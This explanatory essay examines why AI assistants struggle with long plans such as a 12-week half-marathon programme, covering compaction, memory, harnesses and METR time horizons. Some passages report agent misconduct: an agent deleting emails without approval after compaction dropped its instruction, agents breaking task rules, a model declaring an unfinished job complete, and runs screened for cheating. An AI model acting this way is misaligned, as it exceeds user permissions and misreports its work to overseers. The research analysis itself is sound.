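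Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, found a similar narrowing when they asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 how long an expert would need to fix problems in real software. The models' estimates for jobs of one to four hours were nearly the same as for longer ones. On a set of security puzzles, both models ranked the puzzles by solving time broadly correctly, but their estimates were longer than the time to the first recorded solution in a competition. Estimates for an ordinary expert ought to be longer than that.

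METR (2026) had GPT-5 read summaries of coding sessions and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have taken without AI. On average, its estimates were within a factor of two to three of 34 estimates by METR's staff, and they were usually higher. The staff were also estimating, so the comparison measures agreement rather than accuracy.

All of this evidence comes from software and security work, mostly jobs of minutes or hours. It suggests that models estimate how long human work takes only roughly, but well enough to make a schedule worthwhile if it allows for errors. GPT-3.5 wrote its 12-week strength programmes without a clock, and setting an end point takes only a start date and a goal. The lack of a clock is therefore a weak explanation for why a first reply has no schedule, though it explains much better why nobody reopens a plan.

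### Acting as if no time had passed

If assistants lacked only dates, adding them to every message should help a good deal. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, using 1,864 conversations in which an agent had already looked something up and the user then asked a related question. They gave each conversation three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last message. The agent had to choose between answering from what it already had and looking again. For example, it should look up a share price again after an hour, but not the radius of the Earth.

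At least five people judged each case, and the researchers kept the 3,016 on which the judges clearly agreed. They scored 18 models so that random guessing would get 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55%, which is unsurprising because its input didn't show the gap in time. With a timestamp on every message, no model passed 65%.

Most models responded to timestamps by looking things up more often, even when people thought it unnecessary. They also looked things up more often in longer conversations, as if the number of messages showed how much time had passed. Stating the elapsed time outright, so the model didn't have to subtract timestamps, helped little.

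These results seem to clash with those of Wang and colleagues, whose models handled time fairly well. The researchers showed six open models 300 pairs of replies and asked which reply had taken longer to write. Without timestamps, the models were right in 67% to 92% of cases, mostly by comparing length. The researchers then added false timestamps that gave the longer reply the shorter time, along with the true length of each reply. The two smallest models fell to 13% and 16% because they judged by length and ignored the timestamps. Two models that reason before answering still followed the timestamps at least 94% of the time.

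The results probably differ because Wang and colleagues asked about time directly, while in the conversations that Cheng and colleagues used, the user asked about something else and the model had to infer that the gap mattered. The Qwen3 models' reasoning texts support this explanation, since fewer than 4% contained a timestamp and most had no word for time at all. Similarly, when a runner asks only what to run today, the date may be in the conversation, but the assistant still has to connect it with the plan.

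A general reminder to consider elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed instructions with examples helped advanced reasoning models such as o3, but few others. Training small open models on some of the cases greatly improved their results on the rest, so the weakness seems to be a learned behavior that developers can change. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and AgentTime didn't repeat this test on newer ones, which may exceed the 65% ceiling.

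### How an assistant starts a session

A language model never starts running by itself, so when an assistant appears to write first, a timer has triggered it. The user, or the assistant during a conversation, saves an instruction and a time, such as "every Sunday at 18:00, ask how the long run went". At that time, the software sends the instruction to the model as if it were a new message, perhaps with the date and some stored notes. The model writes a reply, and the app delivers it as a notification.

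In a standing agent, the harness can run the model at regular intervals or when something happens, such as an email arriving, and give it tools to act on what it finds. OpenClaw is a well-known open-source program for running such agents.

Mainstream assistants can now start a session through simple scheduling features, although a plain chat still doesn't. ChatGPT has scheduled tasks, and Google added a similar feature, called scheduled actions, to its Gemini app in 2025.

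The user still has to set the timer, or agree when the assistant suggests one. The saved instruction has to point to the plan, or the Sunday message will be a friendly question that isn't based on it. The assistant also needs to find out what happened during the week. Unless it can read a calendar or a running watch, it needs the user to answer, and people are least likely to answer when they have fallen behind. If no reply comes, the assistant can't tell whether the user is ill, has lost their phone or has lost interest.

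A fixed timer can also repeat a plan that no longer fits, such as the original week 7 distance after the runner's illness. Starting a session helps with replanning only if the assistant checks the situation before giving advice.

### Asking today for what a later session will need

An assistant that writes first, or acts while the user is away, must already know enough about the user. In *Ask Now, Use Later*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents collect this information in advance. They created 20 simulated users with 284 hidden preferences in total. One user, for instance, avoids crowded or loud events but never mentions it.

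Each agent first helped a user with a series of everyday tasks, such as travel, shopping and scheduling (568 in all). The user was available and would reveal a preference if asked, but the current task never required the answer. The researchers then took the user offline and gave the agent the record of the earlier sessions and a new task. Each new task depended on one hidden preference. An agent unaware of that preference would naturally do the wrong thing, such as accepting an invitation to a crowded party.

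Wu and colleagues ran eight models under four conditions. For four of the models, the table gives the share of later tasks in which the agent's first relevant decision was right.

| Model | No special instruction | Told it may ask about lasting preferences | Told to ask one such question per session | Given the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.0% | 13.3% | 24.9% | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.2% | 28.7% | 32.1% | 92.5% |
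| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.1% | 32.0% | 26.5% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.0% | 21.2% | 23.9% | 89.5% |

The agents could nearly always do the task once they knew the preference, but they struggled to find it out. Across the eight models, knowing the preference added 62 to 77 percentage points. The two instructions telling agents to ask about it recovered at most 15.5% of that difference.

Allowing the models to ask questions had little effect on most of them. Six of the eight asked at most one relevant question every seven sessions. When told to ask every time, seven of the eight asked about one per session, but only 6% to 10% of those questions revealed a hidden preference. When one did, these seven models later applied the preference 70% to 87% of the time. They therefore had much more trouble choosing the right question than using the answer.

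The test is hard, perhaps unfairly so. The researchers wrote the everyday tasks without reference to the hidden preferences. For 28% of the preferences, none of the tasks involved the kind of action the preference would later affect, so the agent had no natural occasion to ask. The study has no score for a human assistant, who would also have missed many of the preferences. The users were simulated, and their preferences never changed.

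Assistants cannot easily learn by watching a user what they could learn by asking. In *PEARL*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models choose between clashing appointments over a simulated year, and gave them all the dates in addition to feedback after each choice. GPT-5 chose wrongly in 35% of cases, and its error rate fell by only about 9% between the first and last quarters of the year.

A stated goal should make it easier for an assistant to find the right questions to ask. For the half marathon, these include which weekends are free and whether the user would welcome a message every Sunday. The agents that Wu and colleagues tested had no such goal. They also asked questions only in sessions that were already under way, so their scores do not measure how well an agent would choose when to start one.

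## The view that too little survives between sessions

Suppose an assistant asks a runner the right questions in January and writes a good half-marathon plan. It can use the runner's answers in February only if the software passes them to the model again. On this view, current models can plan well enough, and the assistant struggles because the system around the model loses the plan.

The results of the hidden-preference tests fit this view, since the same models did far better once they were given the preference. But they received it in a single clear statement, while a real product has to extract such facts from weeks of conversation.

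### From January's conversation to February's

When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, a simple program may cut the oldest messages. Most coding harnesses instead have the model summarise the conversation, a process developers call compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. The harness counts the tokens used and, when they reach a threshold, typically 90–95% of the window, asks the model to summarise its work. It then clears the conversation and gives the model the summary with an instruction to continue. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that anything the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model in that session.

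When a session ends, the next one starts blank unless the product has saved something. Anthropic's developer guide *Memory tool* describes one way to do this, in which Claude can create, edit and delete text files in a folder that the developer's software stores. Built-in instructions tell Claude to check this folder before doing anything else, and to assume that it could lose its context at any moment. Other systems save facts in a database and search it. Chen and colleagues describe an influential early design that ranked each entry by how recent, important and relevant it was.

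To use a fact from January in February, the system must save it, keep it through later edits, and find it again. If each step worked 90% of the time, the system would succeed about 73% of the time.

Because the runner's plan and weekly reports are short, the break between sessions matters more here than compaction. Compaction starts to matter if the runner keeps everything in one endless conversation or pastes in months of data from a running watch. The system must then choose what to keep before anyone knows what the runner will ask next. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that irreversible choices of this kind can cause failures, and recommends storing the full log outside the context window.

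### A summary that keeps the goal

This invented example shows what a reasonable-looking summary can lose.

| January conversation | Summary |
|---|---|
| Half marathon on Sunday 28 March | Training for a spring half marathon |
| Build the long run to 18 km | Building the long run to 18 km |
| Add about 1.1 km a week at most | — |
| Faster increases caused shin pain last year | — |
| Ask before changing the peak distance | — |
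| Last long run: 11.3 km | Last long run: 11.3 km |

An assistant could carry on from this summary without noticing a problem. It could take "spring" to mean May, which would leave plenty of time to reach 18 km after the illness. Without the weekly limit, it might suggest adding 2.2 km a week. A summary that kept the limit but not the reason for it would be only a little better, because the assistant might treat 1.1 km as a rough preference and drop it when time got short.

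### Instructions that disappear

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, showed how this can do harm. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails to delete but wait for approval before deleting any. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before the harness summarised the conversation. After the summary, the user sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions.

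Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted it (37%) and in 2 of the 25 that kept it (8%). When the user repeated the instruction after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so the missing instruction was not the only cause.

The researchers then ran a larger set of tests, in which they placed one of 15 instructions in the first user message of a long history, usually about 100,000 tokens. The compaction methods they tested kept 17% of these instructions on average, but results varied widely. GPT-5.4-mini alone ranged from 6.7% to 98% across test conditions. Many of the histories joined separate conversations, which may have made an early instruction look out of date. But the instructions explicitly applied to the rest of the session, and no method kept more than 28.6% of 126 real instructions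 from software projects.

Shorter histories gave much better results. In one set of agent conversations, about 90% of the instructions survived when the history was 10,000 tokens long. A summary written straight after the runner's January session would probably keep most of what mattered. The risk of losing it is greater if the summary is written after the conversation has moved on to recipes, holidays and a tax return.

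Attaching a separate list of the user's lasting instructions to the summary solved most of the problem. A small model built the list by reading each user message and copying out any such instruction. This kept 90–95% of the instructions. In a two-choice test of whether a model then followed them, the score rose from about 54% to 93–96%.

### Good scores despite lost rules

Stronger models can lose instructions and still finish their work. Salle and colleagues used the same harness throughout, an open-source program called OpenCode, and changed only when and how it summarised. The models had to reproduce research papers, rebuild existing programs, or train small language models.

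Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness summarised at 160,000 tokens or 380,000, even though the lower threshold made GPT-5.4 summarise at least 15 times in an average run. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, scored 0.38 on reproducing papers at the lower threshold, compared with about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 and above.

The program-building tasks came with three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original program. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth omitted about two, even though the harness had specifically prompted the models for constraints that should persist. Each summary drew on the previous one, so an omitted rule could not be recovered. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

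The scores stayed steady, Salle and colleagues argue, because an agent can reread the files it has written, whereas the rules appeared only in the conversation. (Some agents did break the rules, but they started before the first summary, so the missing rules can't explain why.)

The same pattern appeared in 44 real coding sessions, where users had given 269 instructions. Summaries kept 81% of the instructions. They lost 6% of those about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

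Summaries usually keep instructions like the runner's "train for a half marathon" but often lose ones like "add no more than 1.1 km a week" and "ask before changing the peak." A running watch could restore the distances, but not the reasons behind them.

Saving everything may not be enough either. In one version of the experiment, the harness saved the full conversation to a file before each summary and gave the agent the file's location, but scores didn't improve on any of the three kinds of task. The file might have helped with the lost rules, but Salle and colleagues didn't compare methods on that.

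### Memory over very long conversations

A larger context window postpones compaction, but models still have to find and combine the information in it. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with BEAM, a set of 100 conversations between 100,000 and 10 million tokens long. Language models wrote the conversations from detailed, dated storylines, so events followed one another and some facts changed. Human reviewers selected 20 questions about each conversation.

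The questions tested ten abilities. Several matter for a training plan, including using the latest version of a fact, putting events in order, reasoning about dates, and following an instruction given much earlier. Other questions tested whether a model could spot contradictions or recognise that the conversation didn't contain the answer.

Even models with context windows of a million tokens did substantially worse as the conversations got longer, including when they could search the earlier text. Some decline was unavoidable because the longest conversations were ten times the size of the largest windows. The researchers' own system, LIGHT, combined a searchable index of the conversation with the most recent messages and a running set of notes. It beat the best alternative by an average of 3.5% to 12.7%, depending on the model, which is a useful gain but far from a solution.

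These models date from 2025 or earlier. More recent work covered by Chen and colleagues suggests that size is only part of the problem. One evaluation found that memory systems became less reliable as unrelated sessions piled up, well before they ran out of storage. Another tested seven systems on conversations in which later messages revised earlier facts, and their accuracy averaged 27.9%. Questions that required several facts were especially hard.

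A training plan changes in this way. Each weekend's run updates the runner's current distance, and two weeks of illness make the rest of January's table obsolete. A search for "week 7 long run" could easily return the old figure of 14.7 km. But the whole record is short enough for a product to load in full at the start of every session about running, instead of searching it.

### How Anthropic's coding agents pass on their work

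Developers of coding agents have had to deal with this problem because large programs take many sessions to build. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, compares the agents to engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a copy of the claude.ai website. The harness ran the model repeatedly and summarised earlier context when the context window filled up, but the model still failed in two ways. Often it tried to build everything at once and ran out of context partway through a feature. In the next session, it then had to guess what had happened and spend time getting the program working again. Later in a project, the model would sometimes start a new session, see that much of the work was finished, and declare the whole job done.

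The solution was to use the first session for setup. An "initializer" agent expands the request into a list of features and marks every one as failing. For the website, the list had more than 200. The agent also writes a script for starting the program, creates a progress file, and saves a first version in git, a tool that records changes to code.

In each later session, the agent first reads the progress file and the git history. It then works on one feature, tests it, and updates the record before it stops. Anthropic's memory guide says the agent should mark a feature as complete only after checking that it works from start to finish, because otherwise the agent can't trust the list in later sessions.

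Working on one feature at a time prevents the agent from taking on too much, and the list shows how much remains. According to a talk summary from AI Engineer (2026), the team stored the list in JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it.

### A comparable record for the runner

The same method would suit a 12-week plan with a few changes.

| Coding project | Half-marathon plan |
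|---|---|
| Feature list, all marked as failing | Ten long runs with target distances, all marked "not done" |
| Condition for finishing | The race on 28 March and the result the runner wants |
| Progress file | What the runner did each week and how it felt |
| Git history | Earlier versions of the plan and the reasons for changes |
| Test of a feature | The runner's report or data from a watch |
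| Startup script | Steps for each review: check the date, read the record, ask about the week |

The record should also list the runner's lasting instructions separately and word for word, including "ask before changing the peak". On 15 February, the status entry might read: "Ill 1–14 February. Last long run 11.3 km. The 14.7 km planned for this week no longer applies. Peak to be decided with the runner." An assistant that read this would have most of what it needs to replan, even if the runner asked only what to do that day.

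Old results are less reliable for a runner than for a program, however. A feature that passed its test last month usually still works, and the agent can run the test again. The runner loses fitness during two weeks in bed, so "11.3 km: done" is weaker evidence of current fitness in week 7 than it was in week 4. The record needs a date beside every result, and the assistant has to judge whether the result still applies.

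A checklist can also lead an agent to keep going when it should change course. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realised only at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR suggests the model may have been reluctant to undo items it had already ticked off. An assistant could make the same mistake with the runner's table by treating every later distance as an item to tick off.

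### How much depends on the harness

If losing information is the main problem, a better harness should make the same model much more capable. Chen and colleagues take this view and argue that the harness is often what limits how long a task an agent can complete. But they also say that measuring how much the model and the harness each contribute is still an open problem.

The post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* similarly argues that much of the improvement in practical coding in 2025 came from the harnesses Claude Code and Codex, and criticises METR for measuring models without them. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the harnesses from that of the models, because the models also changed during the year.

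METR has tested both harnesses while keeping the model fixed. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It also ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, where several copies of a model propose and rate each action. METR then resampled the results many times. Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of samples, and Codex gave a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. METR considered neither difference statistically significant.

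Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result. METR acknowledges that its versions of the two harnesses were somewhat unpolished, and that people normally use these products interactively, checking the work along the way. METR's tests allowed no human input.

In *AgencyBench*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect for the same Claude model. Their benchmark contains 138 tasks in 32 scenarios, such as building a game in stages, and each scenario takes about 90 tool calls on average. A simulated user tells the agent which requirements it has missed. For ten of the scenarios, the researchers ran each model in three harnesses. The table shows the average percentage of requirements met.

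| Model | Researchers' harness | Anthropic's harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models from the big developers do best in their makers' own harnesses. The evidence for this is strong only for Claude, which gained 20.5 points in Anthropic's harness. GPT-5.2 gained 1.3 points in OpenAI's, which could easily be chance with ten scenarios, and Google's harness was not tested. Two of the open models also did best in Anthropic's harness, so it may have suited these tasks.

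The two studies' results differ most clearly for Claude Opus 4.5. One likely reason is that METR compared Claude Code with a simple harness that already worked well for this model, whereas AgencyBench's own harness may have suited it badly. The simulated user's feedback also made AgencyBench more like the interactive work that Claude Code was built for. A harness can therefore make a large difference, but how much it helps depends on the task and on the harness it replaces.

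Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* describes another comparison that used the same model throughout. Opus 4.5 received a one-sentence request to build a program for making video games. Working alone, it produced a program whose games didn't respond to the controls. In a harness with one agent to plan, one to build and one to test, it produced games that people could play. The run with the harness cost more than 20 times as much. There was only one run of each kind, and the engineer who designed the harness judged the results.

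The same article shows how quickly parts of a harness can become unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when it seemed to be running out of context, so Anthropic had the harness clear the context window and start a fresh agent with written notes. Opus 4.5 mostly did not finish early, so Anthropic dropped the resets. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the work into short stages, and the model worked coherently on a music program for more than two hours. Anthropic kept the planning agent because the model attempted a less ambitious program without it.

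These comparisons all start from harnesses that already let a model use tools and reread its own work. A runner who opens a new chat in February, with no saved memory, has much less than any of these harnesses provide. Adding a short record to that chat would probably help more than switching between good harnesses, but none of these studies tested this on a person's plan. A stronger model might write a better record in January, but without a record, even the strongest model would have to ask for the race date again in February.

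## The view that the limit is temporary

Developers could fairly quickly add a saved record and a weekly timer to any chat assistant, and the models themselves are improving fast. On this view, the trouble with long plans will fade without anyone having to solve it. Models could do programming jobs of a few minutes in 2023 and jobs of about a week by late 2026, so they should be able to do 12-week jobs soon.

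The main evidence is METR's record of time horizons.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's January 2026 set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks, and times them. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, the professionals earned extra for speed or success and had to stop after eight hours.

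METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed a task. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours, the square root of 2 × 8. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a typical task had about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure instead.

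Each model then attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs that passed by cheating. METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. A stronger model has a higher α, and β sets how much success falls each time the task doubles in length. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). For example, a model with a horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6 should succeed on 65% of two-hour tasks, 35% of eight-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks.

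### The trend since 2019

The table's figures for GPT-2 come from emptysqua.re, and those for the later models come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
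| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon has doubled more than 14 times in about seven years. METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was one doubling every seven months. In January 2026, METR replaced its 170 tasks with the current 228 and recalculated. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. Over a year, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3 times, while one that doubles every 131 days grows about seven times.

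Some of the apparent acceleration came from the new tasks. They lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for recent models, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, gives its 50% horizon as 16 hours, the length above which METR considered its measurements unreliable. He objected to the excitement over this result, in part because a 50% success rate is a low bar and a software engineer may oversee projects that last months or years. Naam puts the 80% horizon at about four hours.

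METR's November update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Reaching twelve weeks of full-time work would take 3.6 more doublings. That would take about 13 months at the current pace, until around the end of 2027, or about two years at the old pace of seven months per doubling.

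### How far to trust the curve

The data is weakest for long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the January set, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. The human times in the November set are also mostly estimates.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in the human task times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. If it had, the doubling time might change too.

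Nguyen and Fithian question whether each doubling of task length is an equal step in difficulty. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI models. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relationship between length and difficulty was close to METR's straight line, and they do not dispute the exponential growth.

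The figure for any one model is rough, but the growth is well supported, at least for tasks like METR's. METR reports no sign that the growth is slowing.

### Weeks of programming in 14 hours

MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research group Epoch AI, tests much bigger jobs. An agent has to rebuild a complete program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography, compression and bioinformatics. The new version must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the agent never sees while it works.

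The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 32%. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have solved about 30%, all of them simpler programs.

One of the programs that Opus 4.7 rebuilt was gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The researchers estimated that an engineer working without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 hours at 40 hours a week. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251, which made it about 6 to 49 times as fast as the engineer.

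On one of the largest programs, one run lasted 19 days without human involvement and cost $2,600. No model has solved any of the large tasks, so the run presumably failed, though even failed attempts typically pass at least 90% of the tests. Other software benchmarks often stop an agent after it has spent $1 to $10, which may have hidden how long agents can keep working.

The original programs are open source, so the models may have seen some of the code in training. The researchers' first checks suggest that memorisation doesn't explain most of the results, but don't rule out that it helped.

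The 19-day run shows that an agent can keep working on one job for more than two weeks of calendar time. But the behavior of the program it was copying did not change during the run.

### Paid freelance projects

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in an October 2025 paper of the same name. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients paid for, instead of benchmark exercises. The score is the share of projects where the agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time.

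Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This is strong evidence of progress on work that people buy, but the best model still fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects.

Like a training plan, and unlike MirrorCode, a freelance project also needs somebody to judge whether the result is good. But the index compares finished work, whereas a runner needs advice during the training and has to do the running themselves.

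### The runner's plan is already short enough

METR describes a time horizon as a measure of a task's difficulty, not of how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The half-marathon plan takes a coach about two hours, which is short by this measure. METR currently estimates the horizon of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, at 121 minutes. The comparison is loose because coaching is not software, but if the length of the work were the obstacle, assistants should have been managing about half of such plans since then. A horizon of 40 hours ought to make a two-hour job more reliable, but the assistant would still not know from it that the runner spent the first half of February in bed.

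A faster model doesn't shorten the plan either. Even if it does the coach's two hours of thinking in two minutes, the runner still trains for 84 days. An agent rebuilding a program can run its code and compare the output almost at once, but a runner who adds 2.2 km a week may not find out for ten days that it was too much, and more computing won't provide that information sooner.

The agent also carries out its own steps, such as rewriting a function. The running assistant can only write "12.4 km on Saturday", and the run happens only if the runner has a free morning, feels well enough and wants to go. A good plan has to allow for the times when one of these conditions isn't met, whereas nothing comparable can go wrong in MirrorCode.

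Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. A program can score every task, no other agents take part, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. The runner's plan differs on each count. Free weekends are limited, another person does the running, and an injury in week 8 could end the attempt. Lee adds that goals at work may change during a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether it went well. If the runner starts out wanting a fast time but decides in March just to finish, the plan has to be judged by a different standard.

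A better model may still help, but because of these differences, a model could move a long way up METR's curve without getting any practice at this kind of job. Simulated businesses, in which conditions change over months of simulated time, are closer to such work.

### Whether the skills carry over

Supporters of this view reply that long programming jobs and long plans require many of the same skills. Both involve keeping track of what is finished, noticing that an approach has failed, and changing the remaining steps. METR's typical long task, debugging a system in which each repair exposes a new problem, already involves much of this work. A model that learned these skills on software might apply them to a runner's plan if it also had the plan and an account of the runner's week.

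METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, which is some evidence for transfer. The levels differed, though, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A low starting level may not matter for long if the growth continues. If models' horizon in some field were a hundredth of their horizon in software, that field would be 6.6 doublings behind. With a doubling every four months, it would reach today's software level in a little over two years.

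The evidence is weaker for tasks that can't be checked automatically. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it scored their work as a whole instead of with a program. In one of the judgement-based tasks in its November update, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

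Real work inside AI companies shows a similar gap. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on those in METR's original set. Naam's estimates for Google and OpenAI also show a gap. One reason is that METR's human times come from people who are new to the task. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster, so the same job would count as much shorter inside a company. But the gap Naam calculates is more than 30-fold, so this can't account for all of it.

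OpenAI's researchers already give agents long pieces of work. In September 2026, the company announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents took on more work at every stage of research between January and August, but that high-level planning remained rare. Because the report describes how researchers used the agents, the rarity of high-level planning may reflect researchers' habits or preference for making plans themselves as much as any weakness in the models.

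Agents also seem to do worse as a project becomes more expensive and its next step less obvious. METR compared them with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that METR looked for the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better value only below that budget. People needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, to achieve a 1% improvement, and they spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

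Six models could each spend up to $10,000 per run. The break-even budget ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are a year newer, improved the record slightly, by about 1% and 1.5%. METR calls its estimate of human costs very uncertain, and the models started from a version that volunteers had already improved many times.

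Progress may well be slower on plans like the runner's because of how developers train models. Reinforcement learning has produced much of the recent improvement in coding and mathematics, where a program can check an answer immediately. It is harder to use when success is difficult to define or takes a long time to confirm, and both are true of a runner's training plan.

Models' judgement is nevertheless improving. On METR's evaluation-design task, models were "clearly below the bar" a year ago, and Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar", although METR still didn't consider its designs useful. Two data points a year apart are too few to estimate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so there is no forecast for 12 weeks of coaching comparable to the end-of-2027 date for 12 weeks of programming.

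## Whether plans fail when written or when revised

If a model has learned to please raters with single replies, or picks each step for its immediate appeal, its plans should be poor when it first writes them. If the cause is lost information, the lack of a clock or slow feedback, the first plan should be sound and problems should appear later, when someone has to revise it.

Coaches gave written plans mostly middling ratings, but those ratings cover only the writing stage. Better evidence comes from a benchmark that scores writing and revising separately, and from studies in which people followed an assistant's plan for weeks.

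### Separate scores for writing and revising

*PDEU-Bench* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 214 tasks from 12 areas of everyday life. The models worked in a simulated environment with 94 tools, such as a weather forecast. None of the 15 is among the strongest models of late 2026.

Each task belongs to an invented user with a record of 15 to 25 short exchanges. The exchanges imply what the user likes, such as iced coffee, but the request doesn't mention it. The model receives the whole record and has to write a plan before it uses any tool. After each tool call, it must read the result and write a new version of the plan, even if the call failed, until the task ends.

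A judge marks each criterion as pass or fail. The first plan passes if it follows all the relevant preferences and meets six quality criteria, including covering the goal, putting the steps in a workable order and staying within the constraints. A revision must keep the preferences that still apply, cover the rest of the goal and correctly change the steps that the new result affects. For tool calls, the judge checks only whether the model included the user's preferences, because a correct call can still return nothing useful.

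The table shows the share of tasks that passed at each stage.

| Model | First plan | All revisions | Preferences in all tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.3% | 13.7% | 85.6% |
| Grok 4.5 | 59.6% | 0.7% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.6% | 2.1% | 67.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44.5% | 7.5% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17.1% | 2.7% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (open) | 24.0% | 21.7% | 72.3% |
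| MiMo V2.5 (open) | 15.8% | 19.5% | 55.4% |
| Average of the eight closed models | 41.3% | 5.0% | 83.7% |

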